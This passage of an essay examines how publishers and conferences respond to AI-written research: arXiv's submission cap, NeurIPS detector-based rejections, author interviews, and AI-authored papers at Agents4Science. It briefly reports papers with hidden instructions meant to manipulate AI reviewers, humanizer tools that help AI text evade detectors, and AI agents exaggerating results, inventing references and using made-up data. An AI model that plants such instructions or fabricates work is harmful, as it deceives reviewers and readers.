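In October 2026 arXiv added a limit on submissions to its existing penalties. Each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's behalf that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators dealt individually with those who went well above it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors and improves its moderation. Monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

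Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that invented references are spread across many papers, because a few people may produce much of the worst work while many others occasionally let a false reference through. The cap is aimed at the prolific submitters, and the ban can apply to both groups.

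The cap also bears on whether a person could have checked the work, since nobody can vouch for thirty papers a month. But it counts only the papers a person submits, not all the papers that list her as an author. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap by taking turns submitting, and Victor Galitski, a physicist at the University of Maryland, made the same point. The five flood forecasters could together submit ten papers a month, each listing all five as authors.

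Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let the hours its volunteers can spare set the pace of science. She argues that someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight may get from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human because a person chooses the questions and judges the results. Her argument is strongest for researchers who judge every result, but arXiv can't tell them apart from those who don't without using the moderators' time it is trying to save. The cap also affects careful authors. Rejected papers count toward the limit of two, and Sigurðsson acknowledged that the cap delays some good papers. In October, about 4,000 submissions were waiting to appear.

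SocArXiv, a social science server, allows one paper a week. Its director, Philip Cohen, said there are legitimate reasons to upload three papers at once, but that a rapid series is usually a sign of AI-generated "slop".

In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% monthly growth that would double submissions in two years. Growth had not visibly slowed, though one month is too short to tell how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

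## NeurIPS 2026: proving that a human wrote the paper

arXiv's ban covers only plain traces of unread AI output, such as invented references. In 2026 the organizers of one track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried something harder. They wanted to know whether people had written their papers themselves.

The track takes position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. The NeurIPS call for papers allowed authors to use AI in their research but required humans to write the paper itself, apart from "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state at submission how they had used AI, if at all, and attest that they had followed the rule. The organizers could desk-reject the work of anyone who broke it, meaning reject it without review. The conference's general policy was more relaxed. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) note in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use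 Detection* that it did not require authors to document editing help.

### How Pangram scores a paper

The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% suggests AI text throughout the paper, but the author may still have written some sentences in each window.

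In a blog post on the results, NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs had not expected so many and looked for comparisons. Only 8.2% of position papers scored 100% in 2025, and 2.1% did in a sample of 2026 submissions to the conference's datasets and evaluations track. The chairs also scored 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which was held before ChatGPT was released. None reached 50%.

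Some of the gap between the two 2026 tracks may be due to the kind of work submitted to each. A position paper is nearly all prose and needs no experiments, so a chatbot can produce a passable one in minutes.

Long windows can overstate AI use, because a few AI-written sentences might be enough for Pangram to flag 300 words. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and about 50 words. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to judge. To see how much AI text the detector would miss, the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. These scored 100% on average with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. The chairs chose 100-word windows, with which only about 2% of the submissions scored 100%, and the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

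### 178 rejections

The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, normally with no right of appeal. For another 123 (12.7%), they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | 77 | rejected |
| 80% or more | an author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected | 79 | rejected |
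| 50% or more | authors denied using AI or made no statement | 22 | rejected |
| 80% to 90% | none | 123 | asked for evidence |

The first row looks too small, since it has 77 papers and 12.7% of the submissions is about 123. The missing papers may be in the second row because their authors also met its conditions, though the chairs do not explain this.

The thresholds could let a wholly machine-written paper escape automatic rejection, since three of the ten papers that ChatGPT generated scored below 90%. Under the harsher rule in the second row, a doctoral student whose paper scored 85% lost the chance to present evidence if her professor had a different submission rejected, even though she may never have seen that submission. arXiv also bans co-authors, but only those of the offending paper.

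The 22 papers in the third row needed a score of only 50%. Falsely denying AI use is a separate offense from using it, and arguably a worse one, because reviewers rely on what authors tell them. But the chairs treated a blank answer the same as a denial, even though someone who left the question blank has not lied.

About 600 submissions scored at least 50%. Subtracting the papers in the table leaves roughly 300 that scored between 50% and 80% and went on to review, evidently because their authors had declared some AI use. So declaring AI use protected authors at NeurIPS, whereas those who declare it to a medical journal gain nothing and may fear a lower rating. This protection could make later declarations less informative, because the safest course for authors who know about the threshold is to declare some copy-editing, whatever they did.

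### The chance of a wrongful rejection

The chairs cite audits, by Pangram and by outsiders, that put the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. If humans had written all 969 papers, a detector with a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one (969 × 0.001 ≈ 0.97). Pangram gave 273 papers the maximum score, and even a rate ten times as high would account for only about ten of them.

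That is good evidence that many authors used AI heavily, but it does not show how many of the 178 rejections were correct. The audits tested Pangram with different settings from the chairs' 100-word windows and score thresholds. They also counted errors on text that no AI had touched, but the rule allowed AI copy-editing.

There is strong evidence that Pangram rarely flags text written without AI. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found that the same version of Pangram labeled one of 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found a false-positive rate near zero, and Pangram's performance largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*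 (2026), a newer version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. A detector may perform better on old texts that were in its training data, a possibility that Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, raise about their own test.

Individual results can still be inconsistent. Freddie deBoer (2026), an essayist who says he never uses AI to write, describes in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* a 300-word passage from one of his essays that Pangram rated 100% AI-written, with high confidence. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human. A score for a full paper is probably steadier than a score for one passage, but his case shows how much the result can depend on where the text is cut.

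Suppose a doctoral student spends three weeks writing a paper that urges AI companies to publish their failed experiments. English is her third language, so she has a chatbot smooth each paragraph, then spends two days fixing places where it changed her meaning. She believes this is copy-editing, and the chairs classed heavy line editing that preserves the author's claims as borderline permissible.

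The chairs tested such cases by taking a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and having GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, alter it in a dozen ways, ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones. It also never flagged a passage that a human began and AI completed if AI wrote 20% or less of it. But with only ten passages, a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all polished texts would still have about a one-in-eighteen chance of making no errors.

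Larger tests disagree with one another. Saha and colleagues had AI models polish thousands of old peer reviews under instructions to preserve their content, and Pangram labeled 3.1% of the results fully AI-generated. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a Google model improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of their improved versions and 80% of the improved versions of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The instructions probably explain most of the difference, because Karr and colleagues asked for prose that sounded more human and did not limit the model to correcting grammar.

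Saha and colleagues warn against applying their 3.1% to whole papers. A 5,000-word paper has about fifty 100-word windows. If each had a 3% chance of being falsely flagged, one or two would be, while a score of 80% requires forty flagged windows. But this assumes that errors in different windows are independent, and they may not be if the whole paper shares one person's style or one prompt. If the student's windows behaved like the abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, her paper would score between 64% and 80%.

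Whether the chairs rejected her paper would then depend mainly on her declaration. If she mentioned the chatbot, the paper would go to reviewers. If she left the chatbot out because she thought fixing her English was too minor, the chairs would reject the paper, with no appeal. Wrongful rejections are therefore most likely among the 22 papers in the third row, although some of those authors surely lied.

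The reliability of a flag also depends on how many people break the rule. If 300 of 969 authors broke it, a detector that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would catch 270 violators and accuse about 7 innocent people. If only 10 broke it, the same detector would catch 9 and wrongly accuse about 10. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make this argument about AI use in peer review, where they expect few violations. The position paper track apparently had many, so its chairs had more reason to trust a flag.

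Pangram also misses some AI text, and its miss rate depends on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite human abstracts and counted how many rewrites Pangram labeled fully human. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent open-weight model from Meta. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version they tested, so the next organizers will have to test its successor.

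An author can also disguise AI text with a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust to one such product. Karr and colleagues used another, and more than 96% of AI rewrites then passed as human. They conclude that honest editing is more likely to be punished than deliberate evasion.

### The appeal file

The authors of the 123 papers had until June 15, 2026, to send the chairs a file showing how they had written their paper. It had to include a link to an online copy with its version history, in which the authors identified three drafts:

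1. one from before they used AI, to show that they had developed the substance themselves
2. one from immediately after the heaviest AI edits
3. the paper as submitted

They also had to supply an analysis showing that the AI edits had added no new substance and that their own later edits were evidence they had verified the result. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence, and authors could withdraw instead of appealing.

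If her paper had scored 85%, the student in Lisbon could have produced this file, provided she had worked in an online editor. The second draft might show that the chatbot changed "some companies" to "most companies", and the third that she changed it back. That correction is better evidence than any detector score, because it shows what the chatbot contributed and that she read its version closely. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that if the record is complete enough, an organizer can verify what happened instead of inferring it from the text.

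Many honest authors have no such record. An author who saves over the same file on her laptop each evening has only the final version. The call for papers asked authors for a statement and an attestation but did not tell them to keep drafts. The chairs expect such audit trails to become the default in later years, which would be fairer because authors would know in advance to keep them.

Someone could also stage a provenance record by having a chatbot write the argument, retyping it over several days as the "pre-AI" draft, and then having a chatbot polish it. The version history shows when words entered a document but not who thought of them. Staging a record takes effort, though, which will deter people who used AI to save effort. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) observe in *greCAPTCHA* that provenance records burden both the authors who keep them and the people who inspect them, and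 the NeurIPS chairs had up to 123 to read.

The chairs do not appear to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded, which is a pity because the files were the best available check on the detector. If half the authors had proved that they wrote their own papers, the 80% threshold would look reckless. If nearly all had withdrawn, that would have given the threshold some support, although authors who wrote their own papers but saved no drafts might also have withdrawn.

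### What the prose can show

The chairs accept that people can use AI to write responsibly, by checking every line and letting it rephrase only their own ideas, but they object that a reader cannot see whether the authors did so. A reviewer faced with AI prose must either trust the authors' declaration or verify everything herself, and the chairs thought there were too many suspect papers to rely on declarations. They argue that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to check it, so the authors should have to prove that they used AI properly. Reviewing for the track was also double-blind, so reviewers could not take the authors' reputations into account.

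Human prose doesn't directly prove that anyone checked the work either. It was useful evidence because it took labor, and few people would spend three weeks writing up an argument they had never thought through. AI has removed that labor for careful and careless authors alike, so a paper's style is now much weaker evidence about the person who submitted it. Karr and colleagues similarly point out that detectors pick up traces of a model in the wording but cannot determine who owns the ideas.

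The student checked her paper and can explain and correct it. A man who asks a chatbot for a position paper on a fashionable subject, runs it through a humanizer and submits it unread can't explain or correct his, though it also carries a real name. Yet her paper might be rejected while his scores 0% on an AI detector. Rejection is a mild penalty, since either author can submit the paper elsewhere.

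The rule is still partly defensible despite this objection. The chairs had hundreds of suspect papers and only a few weeks, and someone who submits a wholly generated paper is on average less likely to understand it than someone who wrote their own. A detector's result can therefore justify a closer look, but it is a poor reason to reject a paper with no appeal.

### Asking the author

A more direct test is to question the author. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes a small trial at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk about them. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one agreed to a meeting but did not turn up. Shah asked the other seven about the problem their paper addressed,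 the meaning of its symbols, the results it claimed and finer technical points. Three could not answer the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten papers. Because the papers were already due for rejection, the trial cannot show how common such authors are among submissions generally.

Payan, Shah and colleagues have proposed turning such interviews into a supervised exam. Their prototype, greCAPTCHA, uses an AI model to write questions about a manuscript and the author's stated contribution to it. The author has to spot a planted error, justify an unexplained choice, define a concept the paper takes for granted and describe conditions in which the method would fail. In a test, 31 researchers each answered eight questions on one of their own papers and eight on a paper they did not know, with 15 minutes for each set. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than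 a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

An editor faces a harder comparison, because the researchers had never seen the unfamiliar papers, whereas a person who signs an AI-written paper can study it before the exam. Payan and colleagues might not object, because a signer who studies the paper until she can defend it has become more answerable for it. They also say that a good score shows only that someone could have checked the work, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data. A bad score should not count as proof of a violation either, since a real contributor may struggle with questions outside her part of the work.

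### Reviewers who decline

Reviewers can act without waiting for organizers. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) invites them to decline any paper whose prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, hosts the statement on her website and maintains it with Auyon Siddiq of UCLA. They argue that reviewers give their time assuming that authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them. If AI seems to have written most of the text, a reviewer has less reason to assume this and may prefer to review another paper.

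Hullman and Siddiq concede that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were. They ask only that reviewers have reasonable grounds and know the limits of their evidence, and they do not recommend a detection method. They also say that evidence of AI text alone should not decide whether a paper is accepted, and that the commitment does not excuse reviewers who breach their agreements by uploading confidential manuscripts to detection services.

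Declining to review needs less proof than rejecting a paper, because a volunteer may refuse for any reason and accuses nobody. But the student in Lisbon could not answer a reviewer who declined because of her polished English, and she might never learn the reason. If many reviewers joined, papers like hers would wait longer or go to whoever was left. Hullman and Siddiq hope to avoid this by pressing journals and conferences to provide stronger assurance before sending papers out for review. They do not regard judging prose as a long-term solution.

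Journals may be slow to act on undisclosed AI use. The political scientist Kevin Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, writes that in two months three reputable journals asked him to review papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three required authors to disclose AI use, but in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would do nothing but that he could raise his concerns in a critical review. Munger wants editors to reject bad AI-written papers for being bad, so that nobody has to prove who wrote what. But someone still has to read a paper to find out that it is bad, and the NeurIPS chairs wanted to spare their reviewers that work.

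## Agents4Science: a conference that names AI as first author

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference held on October 22, 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and refused papers that people had mostly written themselves. Its organizers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, also used AI systems as reviewers. The following year, the chairs of NeurIPS, a larger conference, rejected papers that an AI system had probably written.

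On the conference's home page, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organizers argue that the usual ban on AI authors encourages researchers to hide or play down what AI did, which makes its part in research hard to study. The very low disclosure rates in medical journals suggest they are right that researchers hide AI use. They called the conference a controlled, low-risk environment for working out norms of attribution.

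### What the humans had to do

Agents4Science told authors that the AI should act like a sole first author by doing the coding, making the figures and writing the text. Humans could advise by offering ideas, checking outputs and giving feedback, but the organizers also welcomed papers that an AI had written with no human input.

Human co-authors did have to document their part. For each of four stages (developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the data, and writing) they chose a letter:

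- A: humans did at least 95% of the work
- B: humans did 50–95%
- C: AI did 50–95%
- D: AI did at least 95%

They briefly explained each letter and described any limitations they had noticed in the AI. A second checklist, adapted from NeurIPS, covered methods and ethics, including whether the paper reported error bars. Neither checklist had a question about which human would answer for the paper or whether any human had checked it. Medical journals require authors to promise that they will answer for the paper.

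The geriatrician whose agent studied sleeping pills and falls would fit these rules well, although her paper would have no author under a strict reading of the medical journals' criteria. The byline would list the agent first and her second. She would probably declare an A for the hypothesis, since the question was hers, and a D for everything else. Her colleague at the other hospital could then see that an AI had designed the study, but not which date it had used for each fall.

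### What they declared

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report the organizers' results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. The conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. The organizers reviewed the other 253 and accepted 48. All 48 had an AI model as first author, and about a quarter credited more than one model.

| Declared share of AI work | All submissions | Accepted papers |
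|---|---|---|
| D at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Humans contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Bianchi and colleagues interpret the drop in the first row as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. They may be right, but the drop amounts to about four of 48 papers, and the second row barely changes.

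The letters are also only as reliable as the people who chose them. Two papers that used the conference's checklists show this problem: *LECTOR* (2025), about software for learning vocabulary, and *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), about what Reddit users want from chatbots.

| Stage | *LECTOR* | *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | C. People gave a direction and some papers, and AI did the rest. | B. AI developed the topic, theory and hypotheses, and a person approved or rejected its ideas. |
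| Experiments | D. AI did the work, and people watched for departures from the research goal. | B. AI designed and built everything, and people helped when it got stuck. |
| Analysis | D. AI did the work, and people verified it. | A. AI did the work with no human contribution. |
| Writing | D. AI did nearly all of it. | B. AI produced all the content. |

The explanations in the right-hand column describe work done almost entirely by AI, but the letters beside them mean mostly human work. Whoever filled in the form probably read the scale backwards. Anyone compiling statistics from the letters would count this paper as mostly human work.

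Authors also had a motive to exaggerate the AI's share, because the conference did not accept work done mainly by humans. Many resisted, since about 43% of submissions declared at least one stage done mostly by humans. At a medical journal, the temptation is to understate the AI's share.

### Invented references and lenient reviewers

The organizers ran an automated search for every reference in every submission and flagged those they could not match. They found no problem in 111 papers, about 44%. The other 142 had at least one suspect reference. Some of these were probably real works that the search missed, since such software can be very unreliable, but authors also reported bad references themselves. One wrote that a high proportion were invented or only loosely relevant. Others complained of faulty code, results that the AI exaggerated and a lack of original ideas. The organizers also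 found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither.

Three AI models scored each paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 then went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews.

| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 3.0 | 1.09 |
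| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected its authors of reporting only favorable results. Gemini could not score above 6, so if it nearly always scored higher than the humans, they typically gave these papers about 3. That is below the average of 4 that got the papers through, and one lenient reviewer seems to have raised many of them to that average.

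The AI reviewers were better at finding contradictions. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one noticed that another paper gave two different values for the same statistic. More recent evidence is more favorable to AI reviewers: *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that people involved in reviewing preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, in a 2026 trial at the AI conference AAAI.

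For the 174 papers below the cut, though, the human co-authors were the only people in the process with a chance to catch a mistake. No human expert scored those papers, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers rejected good work.

### What an AI's name adds to the byline

People who want to list AI as an author argue first that doing so makes the record more truthful. If the geriatrician's paper carries only her name, readers will assume that she analyzed the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that credit should follow causal contribution to the ideas, whoever wrote the final paper. An AI system would earn substantive credit if it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Someone would also have to keep records of the prompts, outputs and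 human interventions to prove it. Agents4Science required much less, and took co-authors' word that an AI had earned first authorship.

Listing the AI should also stop humans from collecting credit they did not earn. The AI cannot benefit from credit itself, so including it in the byline mainly reduces the credit the humans receive. One of the conference's three prize-winning papers simulated a job market with AI agents, and its authors declared that AI had done most of the work at every stage. Yet the program on the Agents4Science (2025) site lists the paper under four human names, and Bianchi and colleagues cite it as "Terragni, S. et al." Hiring committees are unlikely to consider the AI's role if the conference's own organizers leave it out.

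A third argument is that readers will know which errors to look for, and the evidence for this one is more encouraging. The paper about Reddit users reports that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes used test code and made-up data and lost track of earlier work. A reader who knew this would check the paper for such slips and find some. It counts ten types of user in one passage and eleven in another. It also reports that two GPT-5 models gave extremely short replies with no measurable warmth or formality, and presents this as confirmation of users' complaints, although it is more likely that the requests failed. But this warning comes from the disclosure at the end of the paper, and it would be as useful if the byline listed only humans.

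### A name that cannot answer

The editors' organizations refuse AI authors because software cannot take responsibility for a paper. Resnik and colleagues object even to calling such a system a "scientist". New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, says in its guidelines that authorship implies agency and responsibility and so belongs to humans. A researcher who helped write the guidelines told the Science Media Centre that the conference was acceptable as an experiment but would break them if people treated it as a venue for real research.

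One worry is that a name in a byline tells the reader less if some of the authors listed can't answer questions about the work. This matters little when the first author is called GPT-5, since nobody will write to it for the data, but it matters a great deal when the AI has a human-sounding identity. In an experiment called Project Rachel, an invented AI scholar published more than a dozen papers, gathered citations and received an invitation to review from a journal editor. *Project Rachel* (2025) concedes that an AI system cannot vouch for the integrity of research.

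Two of them have since proposed a remedy. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) would give each AI author a permanent public identifier that records its model, its version and the human who operates it. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID iD, the identifier many researchers already use, so an editor who found fabricated data would know whom to contact. The login would also make it harder to publish AI-generated work under a stranger's name, as happened to the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis. But the scheme only works for operators who register, and someone who wants to pass off an AI as a person won't register. It also doesn't show that the operator understood the paper.

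The other worry is that people will use AI to avoid responsibility for their work, and the conference gives some support for this. Searching for a reference takes a minute, yet more than half of the submissions had at least one that the organizers could not find. The people behind the Reddit paper wrote that their interventions when the AI got stuck did not involve "manual validation or content creation". They were open about this, but they still put their names on a paper they say they did not check by hand. The organizers had told everyone to expect errors, and some authors may have left mistakes in to show what the AI could do alone. The same people might be more careful with a journal submission.

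### Who could answer for the papers

Readers could still find a paper's human co-authors when an AI was named first. The submissions had human co-authors from 28 countries, and human co-authors presented 14 of the papers at the conference. The declarations made it clearer what the humans had done on each paper.

They lacked a defined duty. LECTOR's authors verified the AI's analysis, so they could probably explain it, while the Reddit paper's authors may know little more about theirs than a careful reader does. The conference treated both groups alike. Apart from rejection, Bianchi and colleagues mention only one consequence of an invented reference, a public note on the submission. Under arXiv's later rule, a confirmed invented reference would have led to a one-year ban for every human author.

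The organizers could have closed this gap and kept the AI on the byline by requiring one human on each paper to vouch for all of it, as Rennie's guarantor would. His list of contributors could include an AI, and the objection that it cannot answer for the work would no longer apply, because the guarantor would do so.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least initially, whoever created an AI scientist will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. That is reasonable for a laboratory that builds and runs its own agent, but it makes little sense if the creator is the company behind a general chatbot. OpenAI's models appeared in 30 of the accepted papers (62.5%), but OpenAI did not choose the research questions or decide to submit the papers.

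### Who followed and who refused

As of August 2026, the conference's site showed no second edition. The Indian research company Lossfunk and the university BITS Pilani organized the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc) for July 2026 and named Agents4Science as their inspiration. CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* (2026) is less strict about the byline, requiring either that the primary author be an AI system or that AI substantially support a significant part of the work. Unlike Agents4Science, CAISc has a checklist in which authors acknowledge accountability and explain how to replicate the research. In another track, for problems with checkable solutions, software verifies the answer before humans review it.

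AutoResearch 2026 (2026), a workshop planned for NeurIPS in December 2026, announced a track for AI-led research. Authors submitting to the track would have to supply the logs, code and prompts and state how closely humans had supervised the work.

Larger venues have mostly refused to do the same. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. A Chinese journal of vocational education went further in July 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. It bars AI tools from being listed as an author, a corresponding author or any other kind of contributor, and rejects manuscripts that consist mainly of generated text. That rule would also exclude Rennie's solution.

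Some researchers who could have named an AI as an author chose not to. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used their own system to automate parts of a study on training neural networks. They checked and edited the manuscript, which ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted after peer review. They call the system a tool and say that the human authors remain responsible for the methods and claims.

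The stage-by-stage declaration has spread more easily than the AI byline. Bianchi and colleagues recommended that journals adopt a similar checklist, and *ACORN* (November 2026) offers one for research that uses AI agents. Authors report what the agent did under each CRediT role and keep final responsibility for the research and the completed checklist. They can have the agent fill in the checklist as part of its workflow, but they must check its entries.

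Other authors write their own lists of how they used AI. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists 18 uses, including proposing hypotheses, designing the methods and interpreting the results, and states that AI did not suggest the title. The authors say they reviewed all of the AI's work and take responsibility for it. The list is longer than anything Agents4Science required, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to each task, so a reader cannot tell whether AI suggested one hypothesis or all of them.

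## Mathematics: proofs found by AI

Agents4Science listed an AI system first in the byline, followed by its human co-authors. In May 2026 OpenAI released a mathematics paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, whose only listed author was "OpenAI". The paper named neither the AI model that had found the proof nor any person.

The paper settles a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the number stays below a constant times $n^{1+\varepsilon}$. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that its model had disproved this by constructing, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many values of $n$, arrangements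 with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs.

OpenAI had been testing the model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version under their own names. One of them, Will Sawin of Princeton, then showed in a separate paper that $\delta$ can be about 0.014.

### A company in the byline

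In *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theoretical computer scientist Bill Gasarch pointed out that a paper presenting a proof found by an AI model had no human co-authors. He named the OpenAI researcher who had used the model and the two who had verified its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to this. Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow, also a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) that Bubeck called the result an achievement of the whole company and said people shouldn't single out those at the end of the funnel.

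This is a reasonable argument about credit, because someone who gives a model one of Erdős's problems has done much less towards the proof than the people who built the model. Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about this paper and compares it to the Higgs boson paper by ATLAS, a large physics collaboration at CERN. That paper has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line but lists nearly three thousand authors at the end. Fortnow thinks that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should also list everyone who worked on the model and choose at least one corresponding author to deal with legal matters.

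The author list matters more for accountability than for credit. ATLAS names thousands of people, and possibly none of them can answer for the whole paper. OpenAI's byline left out at least two employees who had verified the whole proof and could presumably have explained it. Readers could instead ask the nine mathematicians who had published their own account, but those nine can answer only for their version.

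Unlike software, a company meets the test in COPE's position on AI authors, because it is a legal entity that can declare conflicts of interest and sign a license. It can also be harmed if the work is wrong. An error in a result that OpenAI had announced as a milestone would have badly embarrassed the company. In this respect a company resembles the government minister in Richard Smith's account of guarantors, who answers for a department without having done its work, though a minister is a particular person who can lose her job.

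Some publishers do not accept this arrangement. ACM, the computing society, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" and does not currently permit collective authorship, according to the criteria that the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. OpenAI would have to name people as authors to publish in an ACM journal.

### One prompt, a student and a tireless mathematician

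Fortnow also considers what will happen when anyone can use such a model. He thinks a released model is a tool, so researchers should disclose what it did but no longer need to include its makers as authors. An outsider who settles an open question with a single prompt would not have to add OpenAI as a co-author.

This is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's reason. The people who built the model contribute as much to the outsider's proof as they did to the unit distance proof, so if building it made them authors in May, they should still count as authors when an outsider uses the released model. A better reason for treating OpenAI as the author in May is that its own staff chose the problems, ran the model and checked the result. But that reason gives authorship to the people who do this work, rather than to those who built the model.

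It is less clear whether the outsider herself deserves to be an author. She fails a strict reading of the medical journals' criteria, like the geriatrician whose agent studied sleeping pills. Mathematicians have no such checklist, but they have a sense that authors should understand their papers. In Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), Gasarch gives the example of a mathematician who worked on a conjecture and declines co-authorship with the people who solved it because she doesn't really understand the final paper. By that standard, the outsider could be an author if she had studied the proof until she could defend it. Otherwise she could still announce the theorem, but she could do little to explain why it was true.

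In another of Fortnow's puzzles, a researcher writes a paper with a student by email, and they seem to put in equal effort. She then discovers that the student was mostly feeding her emails to ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper but feels it would be strange to call the researcher its sole author.

The case is strange because half the credit now belongs to nobody, which Danaher and Nyholm call an achievement gap. Accountability is easier to settle. The researcher has been using a chatbot through the student without knowing it, and only she can now answer for the result. She had relied on the student to stand behind his half, as co-authors do, so she now has to check it as she would any AI output. She also has to correct any false statement about AI use that she made in good faith.

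Fortnow then imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes one. He says the author is whoever built it, but leaves open whether someone who just tells an ordinary AI agent to prove theorems is an author. In both cases a reader could find someone to contact, but that person may not have read the paper. An owner could study one paper a year, but if the agent writes one a day in fields she has never worked in, she is no better able to check them than the manager with three hundred reports to sign.

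### Two people sign a machine's proof

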